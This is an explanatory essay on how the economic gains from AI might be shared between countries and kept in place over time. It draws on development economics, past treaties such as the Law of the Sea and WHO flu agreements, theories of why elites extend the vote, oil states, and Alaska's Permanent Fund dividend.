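Many countries have escaped poverty by selling cheap labour. South Korea and then China began by exporting simple factory goods, and used the income and experience to move into more valuable industries. Bangladesh is still at an earlier stage and earns more than four-fifths of its export income from clothing.

AI and robots could make this route much harder. Suppose an American bank pays a call centre in Manila $6 for an hour of calls, and the staff could otherwise earn $2 an hour locally. If an AI system handles the same calls for $2, the bank saves $4 an hour and the workers lose $4. The world is no richer in this example, because the AI uses $2 of resources and the workers go back to producing $2 of something else. The switch just moves $4 an hour from the Philippines to the United States, and the Philippine government cannot tax the bank's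 savings.

In *The Missing Institution*, an essay for the Windfall Trust, Yelizarova expects companies to move production back to their home countries if machines undercut even the lowest wages. O'Keefe and colleagues write that new technologies tend to need skills that are scarce in poorer countries, and that modern supply chains leave little room to use more workers in place of machines. If rich countries lost jobs first, their households would also buy fewer imports.

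Yelizarova cites a PwC forecast that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with only $1.7 trillion reaching the Global South outside China. PwC published that forecast in 2017, long before current AI systems existed, so it is at best a rough guide to how the gains will be split.

The damage would probably be uneven. In early 2025, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al.) found AI much more useful for software-intensive tasks than for manual work. If that remains true, call centres and outsourced programming in the Philippines and India are in more immediate danger than Bangladeshi clothing factories.

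AI could also help poorer countries more than rich ones in some ways. A village without a doctor has more to gain from good medical advice than a city with several hospitals. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries, in which 80% of respondents from sub-Saharan Africa, the poorest region, thought AI's benefits were likely to reach their region. But all the respondents had reliable internet access, which most people in sub-Saharan Africa lack.

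### Money, access or the capacity to build

Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, divide international benefit sharing into three kinds: money from AI, access to AI systems, and the resources needed to develop them.

Money is the most flexible way to share gains, because people can spend it on food or school fees as well as on AI. It also does the least to spread dangerous technology. Companies could pay it directly, or governments could tax AI profits and raise their foreign aid budgets. A signatory earning 2% of world output would owe $268 billion a year, more than the roughly $212 billion that rich countries gave in foreign aid in 2024.

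The main difficulty is getting voters to agree. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, but Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 donor countries exceeded that target in 2023. Meeting the target would have roughly doubled total aid. Donors would also have to choose between paying people directly, which lets outsiders decide how a country's resources are divided, and paying governments, some of which are corrupt.

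Sharing access can be much cheaper. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh contrast an invention that was kept secret with one that was shared. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps for difficult births in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, while mothers and babies died for lack of them. Volvo developed the modern seat belt in 1959 and let other manufacturers use the patent for free. An AI developer that publishes its model can help people abroad in a similar way, though unlike a seat belt, the model needs computers and electricity every time someone uses it.

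Price is one barrier. In January 2025, ChatGPT's $20 monthly subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Developers could charge less there, as Netflix and Microsoft already do, but customers in rich countries might fake their location to get the discount. Prices for a given level of ability have since fallen steeply, so infrastructure is probably the bigger barrier now. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. A recent study that Dennis and colleagues cite found that 47% of people in the region's cities were online, compared with 12% in rural areas.

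A connection doesn't guarantee a useful AI service. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* (November 2026), a UN scientific panel found large gaps in AI performance in many underrepresented languages, and found that safety protections are easier to bypass in some of them. Tools designed for particular tasks in health and farming have done better. The panel's findings support the case for what a Windfall Trust article calls pro-development AI, which lower-income communities help build for their own needs.

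The third option is to share the capacity to build AI, including computing power, training, data and technical knowledge. This would give poorer countries the most control, because a foreign company couldn't cut them off or decide which languages to support. Several governments could pool computers for researchers, as European countries pool equipment for particle physics at CERN. Companies could also fund university courses, though only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022.

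This is also the most expensive option, and each resource is of little use without the others. A country with chips but no engineers can't do much with them. The security risks are greater too, because a government could use shared computers to develop weapons or surveillance systems. Providing computing power over the internet would let the supplier monitor its use and stop misuse, but also threaten to switch it off during an unrelated dispute.

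### Why a leading state might agree

The United States and China lead in AI and have little reason to give away an advantage for nothing in return. But they may want things from other countries, such as compliance with safety rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests offering AI resources to states that join a safety treaty. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* similarly combines redistribution and technology transfer with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities.

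Dennis and colleagues also think sharing could slow an AI race between countries, much as a windfall clause might slow one between companies. Suppose a government could spend $20 billion on a national AI project with a 10% chance of earning $300 billion. The project is worth $10 billion on average. Now suppose the leading state offers the government a single payment of $15 billion, made after the leader has won, in exchange for dropping the project. The government should accept if it thinks the leader is more than two-thirds likely to pay, because the offer is then worth more than the project.

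Sharing technology could have the opposite effect. If the leader's help raised the project's chance of success to 20%, the project would be worth $40 billion and the government would have more reason to race. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition that show a similar risk. Promising money therefore seems a safer way to slow a race than sharing technology, if the promise is believable.

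A possible bargain to share AI gains between countries has been compared to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries while trying to limit the spread of weapons. The programme spread useful reactors and medical isotopes, but it is a mixed precedent. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor from Canada, with heavy water from the United States, although it had promised to use them peacefully.

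Countries also have other motives for sharing AI's gains that don't require a treaty. A country that shares AI for defending against cyberattacks also protects itself, because attacks spread across borders. The United States already gives satellite-tracking data to China to prevent collisions in space. Leading states also want customers and allies. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. A poor country may benefit from this rivalry if both want its support, but a country that neither needs could get very little, even if its people are the poorest.

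### Who would hold the money and pay it out

O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three bodies that could receive payments under a windfall clause. Yelizarova's essay proposes a fourth arrangement, a global dividend.

| Body | Who would govern it | Who would receive the benefits | How it would reach people without bank accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund | Expert managers from several countries | People whom the most cost-effective projects can help | Through projects such as clinics |
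| Windfall Trust, as sketched in 2020 | Trustees with legal duties to the beneficiaries | Everyone alive, or every adult, equally | Undecided |
| AI for Good Fund | A board that could include governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives | People whom AI projects in areas such as health can help | Through the projects' services |
| Global dividend | Undecided | Everyone eventually, starting with the poorest communities | Undecided |

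The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would probably do the most good per dollar, since its managers could fund whatever worked best. Most of the money would then go to the poorest countries, and people elsewhere might object to getting nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest setting aside a fixed amount for each country, perhaps in proportion to its population. That would make the fund more popular but less effective. They also suggest capping what any one country could receive, to limit the damage if a government corrupted a manager.

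The 2020 version of the Windfall Trust gives people a right to the money instead of leaving it to experts. It could have branches in several countries, so if one government seized a branch, the company would send its payments to the others. The AI for Good Fund would divide its money among teams working on particular fields and close teams that did badly. Its weakness is that it would look for uses of AI even where mosquito nets or cash might help more.

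Yelizarova would fund the global dividend from several sources, including shares in AI companies, national taxes, and a charge on large firms that automate much of their workforce. AI developers would collect that charge by making it a condition of access to their best systems. They would have to cooperate and turn away customers who refused to pay. *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All*, by the campaign group Equal Right, also proposes a global fund that pays everyone a dividend.

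Paying everyone is a practical problem as well as a political one. About 1.3 billion adults have no bank or mobile-money account, though most of them have a phone. GiveDirectly already pays villagers in Kenya by mobile money, which they can exchange for cash at local shops. UNICEF's *How blockchain can transform humanitarian cash transfers at scale* describes AidLink, a prototype that turns digital assets into local mobile money. Neither method helps someone without a phone. A global fund would also need to prevent people from collecting twice, which is harder because hundreds of millions of people have no official identity document.

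How best to distribute the money also depends on the size of the payment. A signatory earning 1% of world output would owe $1.40 per person, and a transfer fee of 50 cents would use up more than a third of that. At 2% of world output, the payment would be $32, and the same fee would take less than 2% of it. It would make sense to fund projects or pay only the poorest until the payments were large enough to send to everyone.

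In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 55% of respondents preferred that a global AI fund with a limited budget give more to fewer people in real need, and 64% would start in the poorest regions even if AI hadn't caused their poverty. About half wanted a small team of experts to run the fund at first, but 69% wanted a large representative council once it was global. Two-thirds wanted the fund to send cash directly to people, and corruption was the most common worry. These results are useful hints, but 67% of respondents were under 35 and all were online, so the survey missed most of the people who would be hardest to pay.

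No such body exists yet. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a planned fund in which everyone born on Earth would own a share, and says that in late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit. Its organisers considered legal forms ranging from a Swiss association to a waqf, an Islamic perpetual trust, according to the Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*. The nonprofit now exists, but IACC's *Adrian Brown*, a profile of its chief executive, describes it as a "policy accelerator" that helps governments and communities prepare for AI's economic effects.

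### What happened to earlier agreements

The closest precedent for a global windfall fund is the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention. It declared minerals on the international seabed to be "the common heritage of mankind" and created an International Seabed Authority to license mining and share the proceeds, with particular attention to poorer countries. As with the windfall clause, governments agreed to share the money before anyone had earned it.

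Rich countries objected to some of the terms, especially a duty on mining companies to transfer technology. A 1994 agreement removed that duty, and most rich countries then joined, but the United States never has. By the end of 2025 nobody had mined the international seabed commercially, so the Authority had no royalties to distribute. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining there, outside the Authority's system. Revenue is lacking partly because mining at such depths is expensive, so its absence doesn't prove that sharing would fail. But countries weakened the terms before there was any revenue to share, and a country with the technology could still mine outside the system.

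Sharing has worked better where poorer countries had something to trade. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO), because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. This led to an agreement in 2011. Under it, companies that use the WHO's flu network pay the WHO a combined $28 million a year and promise to supply it with some of their vaccines or other products if there is a pandemic.

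The WHO's 2025 pandemic agreement would extend this bargain to other diseases. Participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they made during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. But in early 2026 countries were still negotiating the annex that would set the details, and the United States had already left the WHO. It is less clear what poorer countries could withhold from AI companies. They have data, minerals and future customers, but a developer can usually manage without any one of them, whereas a vaccine maker needs samples of the right virus.

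The global minimum tax has gone further, because each country can apply it through its own laws. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% on their profits in every country. Suppose a company books $10 billion of profit in a country that doesn't tax it. That country can collect the $1.5 billion itself. If it doesn't, the company's home country can. If neither does, other countries where the company operates can. The OECD estimated that the tax would raise $155 billion to $192 billion a year.

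The United States wanted its companies exempted from the 15% global minimum tax. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that used its rules against American companies, but dropped the idea after the other G7 countries agreed to an exemption. A wider group of countries accepted the exemption in January 2026. Tax havens can still collect the 15% from American companies, but if a haven doesn't, other countries can no longer collect it instead. American companies still owe tax on their foreign profits to the US government.

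Even without the exemption, the minimum tax would do little for a poor country whose people only use an American AI system. Another part of the 2021 deal would have let countries tax some of the profit that the largest companies made from local customers. An AI company with $100 billion in sales and $40 billion in profit would have had to assign $7.5 billion of that profit to its customers' countries. A country with 1% of the sales could have taxed $75 million, raising about $19 million at a 25% rate. This part of the deal needed a treaty, which can't take effect without the United States.

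Since most of the leading AI companies are American, any similar treaty for AI would also need the Senate's approval. A windfall clause is a contract, so it wouldn't need that approval.

### UN funding and Britain's G20 plan

UN efforts have concentrated on skills and computing rather than on sharing income. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a summit in New Delhi that developing countries needed a global fund to improve their access to AI (UN News, 2026). He set a target of $3 billion for skills, data and affordable computing power, which he said was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to the United Nations. The fund would amount to about 45 cents per person in low- and middle-income countries.

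Guterres has no power to tax companies, so the money would have to come from voluntary contributions. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* lists several ways to raise more, including cancelling a country's debt if it spends the savings on AI capacity and selling bonds against donors' pledges. If donors promised $100 million a year for ten years, a bond could make most of that money available at once, but the total would still depend on what donors were willing to give.

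Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*. The British government also lists beneficial use among the compact's subjects, but it has not proposed that AI companies or leading states share any revenue. President Trump rejects the kind of global AI rules Burnham wants, according to Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*. Adding payments to other countries would probably make American support even less likely.

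## What keeps a sharing arrangement in force

A legislature can repeal a tax, a government can cancel a dividend, and a company can look for ways out of a contract. Any arrangement for sharing AI gains therefore needs someone to keep it in force, possibly for decades. Some writers fear that redistribution will fail when people depend on it most, because the owners of AI will no longer need anyone else as workers, taxpayers or soldiers.

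### The argument from lost bargaining power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that elections are only part of the reason governments treat their citizens fairly well today. A state also needs people to work, pay taxes, run its offices and fight its wars, so it gains from educating them and keeping them reasonably content. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives.

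AI could remove these needs one at a time. If machines do most of the work, owners have little to fear from a strike. If most tax revenue comes from AI profits, a government can let its schools decay without losing much money. Huang and Manning describe this result as "no representation without taxation", reversing an old American slogan. If surveillance systems and drones replace police and soldiers, rulers have less reason to worry about riots or mutinies. People might still vote, but they would have little power to resist a government that ignored the vote.

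*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a future in which governments live on AI profits to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow slowly and govern badly. It argues that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten those in charge. A government living on AI profits would lose the first reason, and automated police would weaken the second. A country that taxed AI heavily to fund a basic income might also fall behind competitors that didn't.

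Drago and Laine also point to an ancient precedent. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could dominate the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm many more men, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Armies of machines could reverse that change.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that these scenarios all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Voters who noticed the early losses might interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to sway politicians and public opinion along the way. That would make interruption harder, so a lot depends on whether voters act while they still have the power to do so.

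### Why elites gave people the vote

Drago and Laine assume that the powerful share mainly under pressure, and Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) make a historical case for this in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* In the nineteenth century, the elites of Britain and other Western countries gave the vote to people who could then use it to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the elites did so to avoid revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's first major electoral reform, told Parliament in 1831: "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow."

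A crowd had little reason to believe an elite's promise of continued payments, though money may have seemed a smaller concession than votes. Unrest comes and goes, and the crowd knew that the elite would have no reason to keep paying once people had gone home.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, T is the most the elite can transfer to a poor household each year, q is the chance that revolution threatens in any given year, and β is the weight people give to next year's income compared with this year's. If the elite pays only under threat, a household facing an elite that is under threat now values the payments as much as a steady yearly income of

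T × [1 − β(1 − q)].

Suppose a household earns $10,000 a year, the elite could transfer another $4,000 to it, and β is 0.95. A revolution would destroy some of the country's wealth but leave the household with $12,000 a year. If the household had the vote, it would get the full transfer every year, for an income of $14,000.

| Chance of a revolutionary threat each year | Most a household can expect without the vote | What the elite does |
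|---|---|---|
| 50% | $12,100 | Pays when threatened and keeps power |
| 10% | $10,580 | Gives people the vote |
| 0% | $10,000 | Pays nothing and keeps power |

If the threat of revolution is frequent, people can trust the elite's promise to keep sharing money, so they accept it without the vote. They don't trust that promise when the threat is only occasional, so the elite has to give up power to prevent a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, with the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state without full democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. Drago and Laine fear a future in which that threat never comes.

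Taxes in Britain rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, which is consistent with new voters demanding redistribution. But Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably contributed to reform too. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found that democracy doesn't uniformly reduce after-tax inequality.

Acemoglu and Robinson also assume in their model that nobody can take the vote away again. They acknowledge that coups happen, but think it is hard to exclude people once they have votes and political parties. Automated police might make it much easier. The history they cite is fairly good evidence that pressure made elites share, but we can't tell from it whether people who already have the vote would lose it once the pressure was gone.

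### Why sharing might continue anyway

Trammell and Ho think the argument that governments support only the people they need may be too fatalistic. Nearly every rich country makes large payments to people whose work earns little, including elderly, disabled and destitute people. These payments would be hard to explain if the argument were right.

They also describe how the wealthy could hold one another to an agreement. Suppose 100 owners of AI each owe $10 billion a year. If one refuses to pay, the other 99 fund a legal system that takes $30 billion from that owner. Each owner does better by paying, even if none of them cares about the recipients. Taxes already work partly like this, because honest taxpayers fund the courts that pursue dishonest ones.

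This protects the payments against a single cheat, but not against owners who change the deal together. If 60 of the 100 agreed to halve everyone's bill, the same courts could enforce the lower figure, and the public would lose $500 billion a year. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that a shock or a renegotiation among the wealthy could upset the arrangement. Three owners could also renegotiate more easily than thousands, so concentrated ownership makes the payments less secure.

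Pensions are weaker evidence than they seem, because old people vote in large numbers, they have children who vote, and most workers expect to be old one day. A better test is what happens to people who need help but can't vote. In 1996 the US Congress barred most legal immigrants who weren't citizens from food stamps and from a benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled. Within two years it restored some of this help, although they still couldn't vote. The cut fits the bargaining-power argument. The partial reversal fits Trammell and Ho's view, though many of these immigrants had relatives who could vote.

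Better evidence would come from a country that no longer needed its people's taxes but still held elections. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, and a steep rise in that share driven by AI would be their warning sign. However, that would show only that a government needed its people less, not that it had begun to neglect them. Stronger signs of neglect would be if support for people without work then shrank relative to the economy, and if cuts fell first on those least able to vote or protest. Trammell and Ho would probably be right if support held up for many years, but if it didn't, people might find out too late to do much about it.

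### What happened in countries that live on oil

Oil states already provide a partial test, because a government can live on oil revenue without taxing most of its people. Drago and Laine cite a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of two countries with similar resource income, a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Each country had a single autocrat in power from the 1970s. In Oman, public services expanded quickly, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, and the rate fell only from 263 to 109.

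A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may still look after them. But Eibl and Hertog attribute the generosity of Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to credible threats of revolt, a kind of pressure that AI might remove. Drago and Laine add that a ruler who shares out of fear can return to repression once the fear has passed.

Drago and Laine report a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway is the best-known example. The economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to its finance ministry, notes that when Norway found oil it already had a stable democracy, working courts, an active press and little corruption. Its government taxes oil profits at 78%.

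This is encouraging for countries that are already democratic, but Norway doesn't test the hardest part of the argument, because its state still needs its people. Only about 30% of government revenue comes from oil, compared with about 75% in Saudi Arabia, and most Norwegian adults have jobs. Evidence from oil states may understate what AI could do, since those states still need human soldiers and police. But many of them were poor and badly governed before the oil arrived, so the evidence may overstate the danger to rich democracies.

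### How Alaska cut its dividend

Alaskans lost much of their dividend even though they kept the vote. A 1976 amendment to the state constitution created the Permanent Fund, and the state cannot spend the fund's principal (the money deposited to be invested) without another amendment. The fund's income has much weaker protection.

From 1982, Alaska calculated its Permanent Fund dividend with a formula in ordinary law. The formula took 21% of the fund's income over the previous five years, slightly more than one average year's income, and divided half of that among eligible residents. In 2016, after oil revenue had fallen, the legislature approved an estimated $1.36 billion for dividends. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half, and legislators didn't vote to override him. Each eligible resident received $1,022.

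In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), a case brought by one serving and two former legislators, the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the state's dividend needs the legislature's approval every year and that the governor can veto it, like other spending. The legislature has set the amount since then, and it doesn't have to follow the dividend formula that is still in state law.

The 2025 dividend was the same in dollars as the first one in 1982, but matching that payment after inflation would have taken about $3,300. This year's $1,200 includes $200 to help with energy costs, and the formula would have paid roughly $3,800, according to the Miami Herald. In June, Walker, who was running for governor again, proposed ending the dividend with a final payment of $10,000 (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*), which is less than three years of payments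 under the formula.

Alaska's politicians cut the dividend because they needed the money for public services, not because machines had replaced the state's workers. The Permanent Fund's yearly payout now provides more than 66% of the state's general fund revenue, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. Alaska has had no personal income tax since 1980, so the main alternatives to cutting the dividend were a new tax or cuts to services.

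Those choices affect rich and poor differently. Losing $2,600 takes 13% of a $20,000 income but only 1.3% of a $200,000 income. An income tax would take more from the higher earner. Keithley (2026), who campaigns for a larger dividend, argues in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment* that dividend cuts spare high earners, oil companies and people from other states a share of the cost of government. He has a point about who bears the cost, but poorer Alaskans also use the schools and health services that the money helps to fund.

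### Making payments harder to cut

In Alaska, the constitution protected the fund's principal, but ordinary law failed to protect the payments. A rule that is hard to amend protects money by requiring wider agreement before anyone can take it. The table compares the obstacles to cutting payments under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it takes to cut payments |
|---|---|
| Alaska's present dividend | A majority in each house, or a veto that fewer than three-quarters of legislators vote to override |
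| A share fixed in Alaska's constitution | Two-thirds of each house and a majority of voters |
| Shares that people own themselves | A tax on the shares, or a law taking them, usually with compensation |
| A contract between a company and a charity | The charity's consent, or a way out that the courts accept |

A constitution can also preserve a bad rule. Minnesota's constitution limits what schools receive from a state fund to the fund's interest and dividends, about 2.5% of its value, according to the campaign post *What Constitutional Amendment?* (Indivisible Twin Cities, 2026). The fund holds about $2.3 billion and has grown by nearly 8% a year, so schools have received much less than the fund could afford. A 4% payout would provide about $92 million a year instead of $58 million. Changing the rule required a statewide vote, which the state scheduled for November 2026, according to *Proposed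 constitutional amendment could give Minnesota public schools more funds* (CBS News, 2026). The rule would suit a fund of AI shares even less, because technology companies pay small dividends.

The delegates who wrote Alaska's original constitution called reserving revenue for particular purposes "a fiscal evil" because it takes control of spending away from elected officials. If a constitution guaranteed large dividends, the state would have to keep paying them during a recession, even if hospitals were closing. High thresholds for amending a constitution also protect whoever writes the rules first, and an AI company could use them to defend a tax exemption. Several states have 2026 ballot measures that would make their constitutions harder to amend, and many advocates object that this limits direct democracy (Lopez, 2026, *Some states will ask voters to make it harder to pass constitutional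 amendments*).

One compromise is to fix residents' share of the payout and let the dollar amount vary. In 2021 a bipartisan group of Alaskan legislators recommended working towards giving residents half of the fund's annual payout. By Keithley's figures, that would cost about 29% less than the old formula between the 2028 and 2036 budget years. It would still be generous by recent standards, since the regular dividend took only 25% of the payout in 2024. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, who helped lead the group, is now Alaska's governor-elect. He plans a constitutional amendment on the fund and has said he would consider protecting the dividend as part of a wider deal.

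One proposal could still weaken the fund by merging its principal with its earnings so that the state could draw on both. Keithley warns that in years of poor returns, legislators could then spend money that the constitution now protects. A limit on withdrawals would reduce this danger only if the limit were also hard to change.

### Giving people a reason and a means to defend them

More voters notice a cut when payments are visible and go to many people. Since 2020, Alaska's legislators have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years, according to the Juneau Empire. The total was $1,702 in 2024, an election year, and $1,000 in 2025. This suggests that recipients have some influence, though not enough to prevent cuts. But politicians can also use dividends to win votes when the state might need the money more for schools or savings. Spending on public services is harder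 to notice, but it can help people whose needs cost far more than an equal dividend would cover.

People who individually own assets can rely on the general protection of property instead of a new decision each year to pay them. Acemoglu and Robinson mention South Korea and Taiwan, whose governments faced the threat of communist revolution after the Second World War and responded by redistributing farmland, about half of it in South Korea and a quarter in Taiwan. Both stayed relatively equal for decades afterwards, before they became democracies. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a temporary transfer can have this lasting effect if it lets poor families start building wealth.

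But the farmers could work their land, whereas people with AI shares might depend entirely on a company's dividends and a government's willingness to protect them. Individual accounts also make it harder to help people with unusually high needs. Later generations receive nothing unless they inherit assets or the government keeps creating accounts. If people can sell their shares, ownership may become concentrated again, as it did in Russia.

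Independent trustees can keep politicians away from the money if they control the payouts as well as the investments. The corporation that invests Alaska's fund doesn't set the dividend, so it couldn't prevent the cuts. Trustees could instead have a legal duty, enforceable in court, to pay a fixed share directly to residents. But trustees can make bad investments or become too close to the companies they invest in, and voters can't easily remove them. Appointing them for fixed, overlapping terms would make it harder for one government to choose them all, but would also delay the removal of bad ones. Schena doubts that today's Washington has the discipline and strong governance that a national AI fund would need.

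Recipients also need to know how much they should be getting. In 2017, Anchorage resident Andrée McLeod asked why officials hadn't published the dividend that the original formula would have produced. Alaska Public Media (2017) used state data to calculate that it would have been about $2,350, roughly twice what people received. A similar check on AI payments would require companies to report their AI income in a standard way, including profits booked abroad. This reporting would cost money and might reveal business secrets. Companies would also argue over which income counted, as they would with a tax limited to AI profits.

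Limits on political spending address a different weakness, which is that owners can pay to change the rules. Suppose a sharing law costs AI owners $1 trillion a year. Spending $1 billion to fight it would be worthwhile if that raised their chance of escaping one year's payment by just over 0.1 percentage points. The oil cases don't show how well spending limits would work, so the argument for them rests mainly on this incentive. Limits also restrict political speech, and sitting politicians can design them to hinder challengers. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the government can't limit what corporations spend independently on elections. An owner whose AI systems answered millions of people's political questions might also influence those people without buying any advertising.

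### Acting early

Huang and Manning want governments to act before AI wealth becomes concentrated, while people still have votes, wages and the ability to strike. Masi and Ricciuti's results fit this advice, and so does Alaska's history. Alaskans protected the fund's principal in 1976, when most of the oil money they expected to "flood" the state had yet to arrive. Few people depended on that money yet, so there was less opposition to saving it.

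Acting early means choosing rules with less information. When Alaskans created the Permanent Fund in 1976, they didn't foresee that it would one day pay for most of their government. A country that reserved a share of AI developers' profits today might find that chipmakers, power companies or landowners earned most of the money. It would also have to pay for any assets it distributed now, before knowing how much people would need them.

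A rule that is adopted early and hard to change is especially risky. A constitution could protect people's right to a share but let legislators update the list of companies that owe money and the way the state measures their profits. Those powers would also let a hostile legislature exempt the companies that earned the most. A country could guard against cuts by requiring a public vote to reduce payments while allowing increases by ordinary law, but an overgenerous promise would then be very hard to correct.
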